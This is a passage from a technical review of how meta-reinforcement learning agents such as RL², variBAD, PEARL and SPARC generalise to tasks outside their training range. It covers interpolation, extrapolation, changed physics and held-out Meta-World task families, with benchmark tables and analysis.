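A robot that always runs at 1.75 would score slightly better than one that identifies the closest trained speed and runs at that, so an average return of about −120 is compatible with no adaptation at all. Ruling this out requires looking at each speed separately. Lee and Chung plotted the robot's position over time for each of the five test speeds, and the lines were farther apart for their own agent, LDM, than for RL². These plots point to weak adaptation in RL² more directly than its lower return does.

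Both groups report returns on these problems as curves. In Lee and Chung's plots, a variBAD oracle trained on the full range had the best test returns on all three problems, while ordinary variBAD had difficulty with the test tasks. The two agents share a design, so the difference comes from the missing training tasks, not a limit of the network. Kim and colleagues also found that a variBAD oracle did well on most of their problems. Their agent, TAVT, which trains on imaginary tasks as LDM does, came close to the oracle's return on the half-cheetah speeds and the ant goals. An agent can therefore do well inside the gap without training there, though RL² and variBAD mostly did not.

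The two studies are not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues ran RL², variBAD and LDM on these problems with Lee and Chung's published code, changing only the task ranges where needed. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that the result is reproducible, but a flaw in the shared code would affect both.

Leaving the training range can't explain PEARL's low test return on the ant-goal problem. Kim and colleagues plotted its paths and found that it missed the training goals as well as the test goals. Lee and Chung trained PEARL for 5 million steps, while their curves for RL² and variBAD run to 200 million on the ant problems. They considered PEARL to have converged by then because its underlying RL algorithm reuses old data and needs fewer steps.

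### Why a wrong guess costs more outside the range

The two-direction ant problem is the only one of the four with any extrapolation, and simple geometry explains why that makes it harder. The main part of the reward is the robot's velocity in the target direction. If it walks at speed $v$ in direction $\theta$ and the target direction is $\theta^*$, it earns about

$$r\approx v\cos(\theta-\theta^*).$$

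Suppose an agent can walk only in the two directions it trained on, 0° and 90°. If the target is 45° (interpolation), either direction earns 71% of the full reward, so the agent can guess without losing anything. If the target is 135° (extrapolation), walking at 90° still earns 71%, but walking at 0° earns −71%. The best available reward is the same in both cases, but in extrapolation the agent gets it only if it picks the right direction.

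Without learning a new direction, an agent would earn 71% of the full reward, averaged over the three test directions, if it always picked the better of the trained directions, and 24% if it always walked at 0°.

Kim and colleagues report that the other agents performed poorly on this problem while TAVT still performed well, and they link the difficulty to extrapolation. But their score averages all three directions, so it doesn't show how the agents did on the extrapolated ones alone. The agents also trained on two tasks instead of four, which alone could have made them worse. The result is consistent with a larger performance drop from extrapolation but is weak evidence of it.

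### Goals at increasing distances past the border

Measuring how steeply performance falls requires testing the same agent at several distances from the trained range. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* for RL², variBAD and HyperX, a version of variBAD that encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states during training. Each agent had to find a hidden target and received a reward of 1 only when it came close. Training targets filled a disc around the start, or a quarter of a disc in the block task. Test targets lay in bands farther and farther out.

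| Problem | Trained distances | Test bands | Farthest test distance, relative to the trained limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, wheeled robot or ant reaching a target | 0 to 0.5 | Four, each 0.05 wide, from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| Gripper finding an object | 0 to 0.1 | Five, each 0.02 wide, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 times |
| Arm pushing a block | 0 to 0.5 | Five, each 0.1 wide, from 0.5 to 1.0 | 2 times |

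The nearest test band begins where the training range ends, so these tests can show whether an agent fails at the border or only well beyond it. Ajay and colleagues write that exploration "fails catastrophically" when the test range is only slightly larger than the training range. The agent efficiently searches the disc of targets it trained on but adapts poorly to targets outside it. On the point and wheeled robots, RL², variBAD and HyperX all did worse in the shifted tests than DiAMetR, the researchers' own agent, which chooses at test time among policies trained for progressively wider ranges.

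One of their side experiments suggests that performance doesn't fall just because distant targets are harder to reach. With the point robot, a variant of DiAMetR kept a success rate close to 1 in all the bands and outperformed RL², so the robot could evidently reach the outer targets in the time available. However, the variant had an advantage, since it could try several policies on the test distribution before settling on one.

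Ajay and colleagues also worked out how search costs grow in a simplified problem. The agent explores until it happens to end an episode at the hidden goal $g$, and from then on it returns there. If an exploring episode ends at $g$ with probability $\pi(g)$, finding the goal takes $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average, which they use as the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance. The exploration that minimises average regret over a training distribution $p$ visits each goal in proportion to the square root of its probability:

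$$\text{regret}(g)=\frac{1}{\pi(g)},\qquad \pi(g)\propto\sqrt{p(g)}.$$

If 50 of 100 possible goals share 99% of the training probability and the other 50 share the remaining 1%, the best explorer for this mix needs about 55 episodes to find a common goal and about 547 to find a rare one. An explorer that visits all goals equally often needs 100 to find any of them. The average number of episodes the first explorer needs rises linearly with the share of rare goals in the test, and it does worse than the even explorer once that share exceeds about 9%. If the rare goals had shared only a quarter of 1% in training, the best explorer for that mix would take almost twice as long to find one. If they had no training probability, the best explorer would never find one.

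In this model, all goals with the same training probability are equally hard to find, however far they are from the border, so the model predicts that performance drops abruptly at the border. Real robots' performance will probably fall more gradually at first, because a robot that explores as far as 0.5 will sometimes overshoot. The explorer in the model also doesn't remember where it has looked, so it needs more episodes than a systematic searcher would.

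The reward also makes a difference. In one test the ant received a reward at every step, based on its distance from the target, so it had information about the task wherever it went. DiAMetR's advantage over the other agents was smaller in this test than in the problems that gave a reward only at the target. The test was also easier because the training distances extended into the outermost test band. They followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.2, so about 8% of them were beyond 0.5 and a little under 1% were in that band. With 200 training tasks, an agent would have seen about two there. By the definition used here, the test tasks in that band are rare but not out of distribution.

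HyperX performed poorly even though its training rewarded novelty. Ajay and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which still concerns only the training tasks. The agent visits unfamiliar places but never learns what to do if the target is there.

RL², variBAD and HyperX performed about as before after 10 further rounds of updates with 25 episodes each. Their original training had taken 1,500 rounds with 25 trials each. This fits with the results of Xiong and colleagues, who needed much longer further training to restore performance. In their simpler navigation problem, the distance between new and old goals still affected RL² and MAML after that training, and both ended up worse when the new goals lay in the opposite direction from the old ones. When agents received reward only near the goal, they generally learned faster than from scratch if the shift was small, and RL² and variBAD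 kept this advantage better than MAML as the shift grew.

### Reaching and pushing inside and outside a box

Kim and colleagues also tested nine agents on two Meta-World problems, in which a robot arm must reach a hidden point or push an object to one. Their results are the most useful for comparing interpolation with extrapolation because the team measured both on the same problems.

Kim and colleagues divided the box of possible goals into 125 smaller boxes, five along each side. The central 27 form the inner region, and the other 98 form the outer region. In the standard test, the 50 training goals and 50 test goals come from the whole box. For interpolation, the agent trains on 50 goals from the outer region and is tested at the centers of the inner boxes. For extrapolation, it trains on 50 goals from the inner region and is tested at the centers of the outer boxes.

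Among the nine, Amago is a memory-based agent built on a transformer, and MIER adapts a learned model of the task with gradient steps. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Reach, standard | Reach, interpolation | Reach, extrapolation | Push, standard | Push, interpolation | Push, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
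| variBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| PEARL | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| MAML | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| LDM | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| CCM | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Amago | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| MIER | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

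These rates come from the version that Kim and colleagues submitted for review. They revised the paper in June 2025, before it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, so the final figures may differ. In the published abstract, they also claim that TAVT improves generalisation on both the locomotion and the Meta-World problems, but they give no rates.

Each column in the table shows a separately trained agent with its own training range, so the difference between two columns is not a generalisation gap. The standard agent trained on goals throughout the box, so it is closer to an oracle for the other two tests, though an imperfect one because it was tested on different goals. Without each agent's score on its own training goals, we can't tell whether a low success rate in extrapolation comes from the new goals or from a poor training run.

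RL² shows the clearest decline, on the pushing problem. Its success rate was 0.98 in the standard test, 0.79 in interpolation and 0.38 in extrapolation, although the test goals were not far away. Along each side of the box, the outer boxes' centers are only a third farther from the middle than the inner region's edge.

The shape of the box suggests that performance outside the trained area fell even more steeply than the averages show. For pushing, the box measures 0.2 by 0.1 horizontally but only 0.01 vertically. Of the 98 outer test goals, 18 are directly above or below the inner region, just 0.001 outside the trained heights, which should hardly matter when pushing an object. If RL² succeeded on those 18 as often as in the standard test, its success rate on the other 80 must have been about 0.25 to give an average of 0.38. The same calculation for variBAD gives about 0.60.

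The flat box also weakens the interpolation test for pushing. When the training goals come from the outer region, about 9 of the 50 lie directly above or below the test area, so the agent has practically trained on some of the test positions. RL²'s rate of 0.79 may partly reflect having fewer training goals in that area, so it is doubtful evidence about a true gap in the trained range. The box for reaching is 0.25 high, so it doesn't have this problem.

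VariBAD's success rate on pushing fell less steeply, from 0.88 to 0.83 and then 0.65. The first drop is within the variation between training runs, so only the second is a clear loss. Kim and colleagues ran variBAD and RL² with code from different sources, so many differences besides variBAD's explicit belief about the task could explain its milder decline. The success rates also don't show whether the inference or the policy failed.

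On reaching, variBAD rose from 0.73 in the standard test to 0.82 in both of the others. This is unlikely to mean that it works better on unfamiliar goals. If the standard deviations in two columns are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of their difference over five runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}.$$

The rise for variBAD was 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.07 based on standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.11. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes similar or larger swings in an earlier Meta-World experiment, where variBAD's success rate moved between 0.5 and 0.8 during fine-tuning on the test tasks. The tests may also differ in difficulty. It is reasonable to conclude that variBAD showed no measurable loss on reaching.

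PEARL's success rates on reaching barely changed, at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48, but it failed about half the time even after training on goals from the whole box. It hadn't learned the standard problem and so had little performance to lose, which makes the small change weak evidence of robustness. On pushing, its rate fell from a high of 0.79 in interpolation to 0.55 in extrapolation, but 0.55 is close to its standard rate of 0.61.

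Different training budgets complicate comparisons between the agents. RL², variBAD, LDM and MAML trained for 100 million steps, and the other five for 10 million. Those five use algorithms that reuse old data, so equal budgets would not clearly have been fairer. TAVT, one of the five, reached 0.98 on both standard problems, so 10 million steps were enough for at least one of them.

Kim and colleagues also ran the competing agents themselves, using published code and default settings, while some of TAVT's settings differed between reaching and pushing. This casts more doubt on TAVT's lead than on RL²'s decline. RL² scored 0.98 on the standard pushing problem, so its implementation worked, but CCM scored 0.18, and its default settings may not have suited the problem.

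### Does extrapolation cost more than interpolation?

Nine agents on two problems give 18 comparisons between the last two columns of each problem. The success rate was lower under extrapolation in 12 comparisons, higher in five and tied in one. Only six of the drops exceed two standard errors: those of RL², variBAD, MAML, PEARL and Amago on pushing, and of Amago on reaching. The only rise that exceeds two standard errors is TAVT's on reaching, at 0.03.

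The extra drop in performance is fairly well supported for pushing, where it was 0.41 for RL², 0.23 for MAML, 0.18 for variBAD and 0.15 for Amago. On reaching, the extra drop was clear only for Amago, which fell from 0.93 to 0.43. RL² lost a further 0.13 on reaching, but its runs varied too much to be confident in that difference. Pushing may be more sensitive because the arm must get behind the object and move it along a new path, while reaching a new point requires only a slightly longer movement. Amago's results do not fit this explanation, since it lost far more on reaching than on pushing.

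Performance fell most steeply for the two memory-based agents, RL² on one problem and Amago on the other. LDM and TAVT, which both train on imaginary tasks, lost at most 0.08 between interpolation and extrapolation. VariBAD lost nothing on reaching. CCM and MIER also showed no clear extra loss, but several of their standard scores were so low that this is little evidence of robustness.

The other studies don't allow the same comparison. Lee and Chung's locomotion tests covered only interpolation, while Ajay and colleagues tested extrapolation but left no gap within the trained range. Their tasks and scores differ too much to combine into a single rate of decline. Together, they show that either kind of shift can cause trouble for ordinary agents. VariBAD struggled at speeds between two ranges it had trained on, and RL² struggled with targets just outside its training disc. The evidence that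 extrapolation hurts performance more than interpolation comes mainly from one study, and mainly from its results on pushing.

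## What happens when the physics changes?

Unlike a new goal, a heavier body or a stronger wind gives actions different effects than they had in training, so an agent may fall over even when its objective is clear.

The evidence about the task also comes from a different place. An agent that is looking for a goal depends on rewards, which may be rare. Changed physics shows up in the state transitions from the first movement, whether or not the agent earns anything. How much it shows depends on what the agent does. Suppose a robot of unknown mass $m$ pushes itself along with force $F$ for a short time $\Delta t$. Its speed changes by $F\Delta t/m$, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ pushes, the evidence for the true mass over a wrong guess $m'$, measured as the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is

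$$\frac{n\,(F\,\Delta t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{m'}\right)^2 .$$

A robot that pushes half as hard needs four times as many pushes to become equally certain of its mass, and one that doesn't push learns nothing about it. Heavy bodies are also harder to tell apart. Distinguishing a mass of 3 from 3.5 takes 441 times as many pushes as distinguishing 0.5 from 1.

When the physics changes, an agent whose early policy works badly also collects poor data for adapting. A hopping robot that falls after ten steps has only ten transitions to learn from, most of them from the fall, and an estimate based on those may not improve its next attempt. When only the goal is unknown, the agent can at least walk properly while it searches.

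When the physics changes, an agent may score low because the new body is harder to control, or because of the encoding or policy failures that Lee and Chung described.

### RL² on six control problems

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reported an early systematic test on six simulated problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a single pendulum upright, and making a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper walk 20 metres. Each problem has a default version with fixed physics, a random version that draws every parameter from an interval around its default, and an extreme version that draws every parameter from two bands outside that interval. The table gives the ranges for three of the problems.

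| Problem | Parameter | Default | Random version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length, mass | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| Half-cheetah | Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Hopper | Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Half-cheetah and hopper | Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Half-cheetah and hopper | Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

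In the extreme version, all the parameters are outside the trained range at once. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained only on the default physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

They compared RL² with A2C and PPO, two ordinary RL algorithms, and with EPOpt, which concentrates training on the episodes where the agent does worst. They built one version of RL² on A2C and one on PPO. Every agent trained for 15,000 episodes. For RL², these were split into 7,500 trials of two episodes, and they scored it on the second episode of each trial.

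The paper's labels differ from the ones used here. Its "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version, which is a test on new draws. Its "extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: from default to random physics, from default to extreme, and from random to extreme. In the first two, the agent trained on a single setting and had no variation to learn to adapt from. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six problems and five runs.

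| Agent | Default physics | New draws | Combined shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no memory | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| A2C, recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO, no memory | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO, recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| EPOpt on PPO, no memory | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² on A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² on PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

RL² did badly even on the default physics, where there is nothing to infer, so its low scores under changed physics are weak evidence about adaptation. The pendulum was its one clear success: RL² on A2C reached almost 100% on new draws and a combined score of 82, compared with 80 for recurrent A2C and 90 for A2C without memory. Even there, the combined score is a poor measure of extrapolation proper. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, a score of 82 implies only that RL² succeeded at least 55% of the time in the random-to-extreme test. For the half-cheetah, where RL² scored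 41, the minimum is 7%.

Packer and colleagues concluded that RL² was hard to train and needed too much data, and that its policy would need more built-in structure to learn about the physics from experience. They partly blamed the recurrent network, because PPO with the same kind of network often failed on the default physics too. RL² on A2C did worse with longer trials, succeeding on 65% of new draws with one episode per trial, 46% with two and 41% with five. With one episode per trial, it differs from recurrent A2C only in its extra inputs. Recurrent A2C succeeded on 72%, so those inputs hadn't helped.

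Tasks further from the training distribution are not always harder. Packer and colleagues found that several agents did better on the hill-climbing problem under the combined shift than on new draws from the training distribution. They traced this to the extreme version of the problem, which includes many cars with a strong push that climb the hill easily.

Later experiments have undermined the 2018 verdict on RL², whose poor scores were most likely due to undertraining. It was trained for 15,000 episodes of at most 200 to 1,000 steps each, or at most 3 to 15 million steps in total. When Kim and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps, it did well on both standard Meta-World problems, although those were different problems with fixed physics. The other finding, that ordinary training on varied physics is hard to beat, has held up better.

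### Robots of intermediate mass

Kim and colleagues included two problems with changed physics in their 2025 tests. A hopper and a two-legged walker had to run forwards with their body mass multiplied by a different factor in each task. The factor was between 0 and 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5 in training, and 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 or 2.75 in testing. Kim and colleagues correctly call these tests out-of-distribution, but every test value lies between the two training ranges, so the tests measure interpolation. The results therefore give no evidence about robots heavier or lighter than those in training.

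The normal body, with a factor of 1, is inside the gap. Agents therefore trained on very light and very heavy robots and were tested on more ordinary ones, which may well be easier to control. Equal steps in the factor also have unequal effects on how a robot responds. For the same force, a robot with factor 0.75 accelerates a third more slowly than one with factor 0.5, while a robot with factor 2.75 accelerates only 9% faster than one with factor 3. The heaviest test robots therefore respond much like robots the agents trained on.

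The results are curves of average return over five runs. TAVT came close to its oracle on the walker. LDM did not adapt, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its training on imaginary tasks that vary only the reward and not the agent's body.

Generating new physics was also difficult for TAVT. Errors in its predicted next states led it to overestimate the return from its actions. It performed best when it blended 10% of the predicted next state with 90% of a next state recorded in a training task. Its imaginary bodies therefore moved largely like the real training bodies, which was enough for interpolation but might not be enough for a body well outside the trained range.

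### Reversed joints

A test by Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, comes closer to separating the possible causes. Their agent, MIER, which Kim and colleagues later included in their Meta-World comparison, works in two stages:

1. A network learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a short context vector. On a new task, gradient descent adjusts the context vector until the predictions fit the recorded transitions. The policy receives the same vector as input.
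2. If that isn't enough, the network relabels stored experience from the training tasks, replacing the recorded outcomes with those it predicts for the new task. The policy then trains further on this synthetic experience.

Mendonca and colleagues first tested changes in reward. They trained a half-cheetah on target speeds up to 2.5 metres per second in an easier version and up to 1.5 in a harder one, then tested it on targets of 2.5 to 3 in both. An agent that stayed at its top trained speed would lose about 50 points over a 200-step episode in the easier version and 250 in the harder one. MIER matched an earlier agent called MQL in the easier version and had the best return in the harder one.

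An ant robot trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle and was tested on directions from the last quarter. The MIER paper counts this as extrapolation, but this report counts it as interpolation because the missing quarter has trained directions on both sides. MIER beat PEARL and MAML by a wide margin. On both robots, every agent's return fell as the test task moved away from the trained ones.

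The physics was changed by reversing some of the robot's joints, so that a command to bend a joint straightened it. The half-cheetah has six joints. Each training task reversed three of the first five, which gives ten combinations, and left the sixth normal. Each test task reversed the sixth and two of the others, which gives ten more. The ant's eight joints followed the same scheme, with four reversed at a time and the eighth always normal in training.

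| Robot with reversed joints | Ranking by return on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | MIER, then MIER without relabelling, then PEARL, MAML and GrBAL |
| Ant | MIER, then MIER without relabelling and PEARL at about the same level |

GrBAL is an agent that adapts a model of the physics and plans with it. Mendonca and colleagues show the returns as plots from three runs, so the ranking of the agents is clearer than the size of the differences between them. They trained all agents on the same amount of data, 1.5 million steps for most problems and 2.5 million for the ant with reversed joints. This puts MAML at a disadvantage because it cannot reuse old data and normally trains for much longer.

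When joints are reversed, the agent can make the robot move exactly as it did before by reversing its commands to those joints. The standard versions of both robots have symmetric action limits and penalise the square of effort, so the best attainable return is the same for every combination of reversed joints. So a lower return on the test tasks can't be due to a body that is harder to control.

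The gain from relabelling is also evidence about which part of the agent failed. In these two problems, adaptation changed only the prediction network's context vector. The policy then improved by training on that network's predictions, so the predictions must have been reasonably accurate. This suggests that the context vector already held information about the reversed joint, but the policy hadn't been able to use it. When Xiong and colleagues trained the whole agent further, they could not tell which part had failed.

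The comparison is imperfect because about 5% of the policy's extra training data was real experience from the test task, and the full version of MIER may have adjusted its context vector for more steps than the version without relabelling. The finding also may not apply to PEARL. MIER computes its vector by gradient descent on prediction error, whereas PEARL uses a learned encoder, which could still have misread the same joints.

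### A hundred unfamiliar racing cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested physical changes on a larger scale, in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were in features such as mass, length, weight distribution and type of drive. They trained agents on the roughly 400 most typical cars and tested them on the roughly 100 most unusual, including a tiny racing kart and a heavy pickup truck. A car can be unusual because it has a rare combination of ordinary values, so the test mixes interpolation with extrapolation.

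Their agent, SPARC, is inference-based. During training it has two policies. One receives the true features $c$ of the car through an encoder $\psi$. The other receives only the last 50 observations and actions, $h$, and its encoder $\phi$ learns to produce the same latent by minimising

$$\mathbb E\big[\,\lVert \phi(h)-\psi(c)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Only the second policy drives at test time. Its history contains no rewards, because the car's response to the controls is enough to infer the physics. SPARC's weights stay fixed and its history restarts with each episode, so it adapts only within a lap.

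Grooten and colleagues compared it with four other agents. RMA learns in the same way but in two separate phases. A history agent receives the same recent experience but isn't trained to match the true features. An observation-only agent receives neither history nor features. The last agent receives the true features even at test time. They call it an oracle, but "informed agent" is a better name here because it never trained on the test cars. The table gives the percentage of cars with which each agent completed a lap, averaged over three runs.

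| Agent | Grand Valley, trained cars | Grand Valley, unseen cars | Nürburgring, trained cars | Nürburgring, unseen cars | Catalunya, trained cars | Catalunya, unseen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | 100 | 95 | 96 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| History | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| RMA | 100 | 97 | 88 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| SPARC | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Informed | 100 | 91 | 99 | 90 | 100 | 85 |

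The losses are mild compared with RL²'s on pushing, though completing a lap is an easy standard on a short track such as Catalunya, which is 1.1 kilometres long compared with the Nürburgring's 25.4. Adding a history alone did not reliably help. The history agent completed laps with fewer unseen cars than the observation-only agent on Grand Valley and more on the Nürburgring, consistent with what Packer and colleagues found for memory in 2018. Teaching SPARC during training what to extract from the history gave it an advantage over both agents on these two tracks.

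The lap times are harder to interpret. The researchers divide each one by the time of the game's scripted driver in the same car, so lower is faster, and count a failure to finish as 2. On Grand Valley, SPARC averaged 1.00 with trained cars and 1.05 with unseen ones, the best of the five agents. Without the failures, its average on unseen cars would be about 1.03, compared with 1.02 for the observation-only agent. SPARC therefore leads that agent on unseen cars because it finishes with more of them, and those extra cars may be harder to drive fast, which would raise its average.

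A second experiment tests extrapolation more cleanly. The agents drove one car whose engine power and mass varied from 75% to 125% of normal in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. The test grid had 320 settings outside the trained range, for a total of 960 tests over three runs. SPARC failed 1 of these, the informed agent 7, RMA 8, the observation-only agent 12 and the history agent 16. For the agents without the true features, failures clustered where a very light car had a very powerful engine, so failure depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

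They also added wind to three walking robots and tested them over a range twice as wide as in training. The table gives returns outside the trained range, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| History | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| RMA | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| Informed | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

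Using history helped agents on the half-cheetah but hurt them on the walker. Knowing the true wind clearly helped only on the hopper, where the informed agent's return was at least 25% higher than any other agent's. This suggests that the other agents lost return there because they had to infer the wind. On the half-cheetah, SPARC did better than the informed agent without being given the wind.

### Failed inference or a harder car?

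Failed inference can't explain why the informed agent's completion rate on Grand Valley fell from 100% with trained cars to 91% with unseen ones, because that agent has nothing to infer about the car. The unseen cars were also driveable, since SPARC finished with 98% of them and the scripted driver must have set a lap time in each for the researchers to calculate their ratio. The most likely cause is that the policy responded badly to feature values it had never received in training. On the Nürburgring, SPARC and the informed agent both failed with about a tenth of the unseen cars, so a harder task remains a possible explanation there.

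A March 2025 update to the game subtly changed the physics of every car. Grooten and colleagues took agents trained on the old version and tested them on the new one without further training. The table gives the percentage of cars with which the agents completed a lap of Grand Valley.

| Agent | Trained cars, old physics | Trained cars, new physics | Unseen cars, old physics | Unseen cars, new physics |
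|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | 100 | 89 | 93 | 75 |
| History | 99 | 89 | 94 | 73 |
| RMA | 99 | 95 | 95 | 82 |
| SPARC | 100 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Informed | 100 | 100 | 93 | 91 |

The informed agent was given the car's features but no information about the physics update. In cars it had trained on, it still finished almost every lap, and its average time relative to the scripted driver rose by only 1%. So the new physics had not made those cars much harder to drive, and difficulty can't explain the ten-point drops for the history and observation-only agents.

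A plausible explanation is that these two agents have to infer the type of car from how it behaves. After the update, a familiar car behaves a little like a different one, so they drive it as if it were that other car. The informed agent can't make this mistake. SPARC could, but its completion rate fell by only two points, so inferring the type of car from its behaviour doesn't have to fail when the physics changes.

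These figures are less certain than those for the unseen cars. The exact percentages correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 412 trained and 103 unseen, which suggests one run per agent. The evidence for the explanation is also indirect, because nobody compared the latents before and after the update. Grooten and colleagues did not report results for an agent trained on the unseen cars or on the new physics, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss an agent could avoid.

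## How well do agents handle manipulation tasks of a kind they have never seen?

When a family of tasks is held out of training, the agent has to do a new kind of job at test time. An arm that has learned to push blocks and press buttons may have to pull a lever, whereas a robot given a new target speed or a heavier body still has to run. The agent on Lee and Chung's grid could walk to any cell, but the arm may lack the movement that a lever needs, so even a correct belief about the task might not help it.

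### Fifty families for one robot arm

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced *Meta-World*, a widely used benchmark for this question. They objected that most meta-RL tests of the time varied only one or two parameters, such as running direction. They argued that an agent trained on such a narrow family of tasks is very unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if it has never encountered one.

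Meta-World has 50 families, all for the same simulated Sawyer arm at the same table. They range from pressing a button to dunking a ball into a basket. (Yu and colleagues mostly call these families "tasks".)

At each step the agent receives 39 numbers. Eighteen of them give the gripper's position, how far open it is, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same measurements for the previous step. The last three are the goal's coordinates, which the software can replace with zeros to hide the goal. The agent outputs four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it. An episode usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

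Within each family, the positions of objects and goals vary. Without this variation, an agent could memorise that anything in one spot is a door and anything in another is a drawer. The variation also makes the families overlap, so that from some starting positions, closing a drawer looks almost the same as pushing a block.

The benchmark has three tests for meta-RL agents.

| Test | Training | Testing | Kind of test |
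|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | 50 arrangements of one family | 50 other arrangements of that family | New draws |
| ML10 | 10 families | 5 other families | Held-out families |
| ML45 | 45 families | 5 other families | Held-out families |

The ML10 test families are closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing an object on a shelf and sweeping an object into a hole. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training families that resemble these, such as opening a door, closing a drawer and sweeping an object off the table. ML45 uses five other test families, including unlocking a door and picking an object out of a bin. An agent's test scores on ML10 and ML45 can therefore differ because of the test families as well as the number of training families.

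### Strong training scores, weak test scores

Yu and colleagues revised the paper in 2021 and reported these success rates in percent, from ten training runs per agent.

| Agent | ML10, training families | ML10, test families | ML45, training families | ML45, test families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

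(One paragraph of the revision swaps the ML10 test scores of RL² and MAML, but its table and its chart of individual families both have RL² ahead.)

RL² learned the training families far better than MAML did, but what it learned was mostly specific to them, and hardly any of its advantage carried over to the test families. On ML10, its lead shrank from 42.5 points on the training families to 4.2 on the test families. On ML45, it led by 29.3 points on the training families but trailed by 6.6 on the test families.

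The gap between training and test scores is a poor measure of generalisation here. PEARL scored higher on the five ML45 test families than on the 45 training families, probably because the test families are easier on average. MAML's gap was less than one point, but the same difference in difficulty could be masking a real loss in performance on new families.

An oracle trained on the test families would be a useful comparison. The closest thing in the paper is a set of ordinary multi-task agents, which Yu and colleagues trained on all 50 families and gave the identity of the current one as an input. The best of them averaged 38.5%. Separate agents trained on a single family each did much better, and one standard algorithm, SAC, learned all 50 families to some degree. So the families can be learned one at a time, and much of the difficulty on ML45 comes from learning many of them at once,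 before any new family appears. Yu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the low training scores.

The scores are also biased slightly upwards, because each is an average of the highest test success rates reached during training. The charts label these rates as maxima for each family. If different families peaked at different times, no single version of the agent achieved the average.

### Transformers that remember earlier episodes

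RL² has to compress a whole trial into one hidden state. In *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, Melo (2022) introduced TrMRL, an agent that replaces RL²'s recurrent network with a transformer. TrMRL turns each transition into a vector and uses attention to average these vectors, giving more weight to those that resemble the current one. Further layers repeat the averaging, and the policy acts on the result for the current step. Melo regarded these context-dependent weights as the agent's means of fast adaptation.

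Shala, Biedenkapp and Grabocka (2024), in *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, noted that TrMRL's transformer received only the five most recent transitions, which leaves out earlier episodes. Their agent, HTrMRL, stores 25 episodes and takes five consecutive transitions from each. One transformer summarises each group of five, and a second combines the 25 summaries into a description of the task. This also takes less computation, because the two stages compare 25 × 5² + 25² = 1,250 pairs, while a single transformer would compare 125² = 15,625 pairs to cover the same transitions.

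After 50 million training steps, HTrMRL averaged more than 80% on the ML10 training families and more than 60% on the ML45 training families. On the test families, it averaged about 35% for ML10 and about 40% for ML45, ahead of TrMRL and the other agents in the comparison.

Those two test scores almost equal the best ones in the 2021 revision of Meta-World, 35.8% for RL² and 39.9% for MAML, but this does not mean that the better memory achieved nothing. RL² did worse in the later study. Only HTrMRL passed 80% on the ML10 training families in the comparison by Shala and colleagues, although RL² had reached 86.9% for Yu and colleagues. A lead over the weaker version of RL² is therefore little evidence of a lead over the stronger one.

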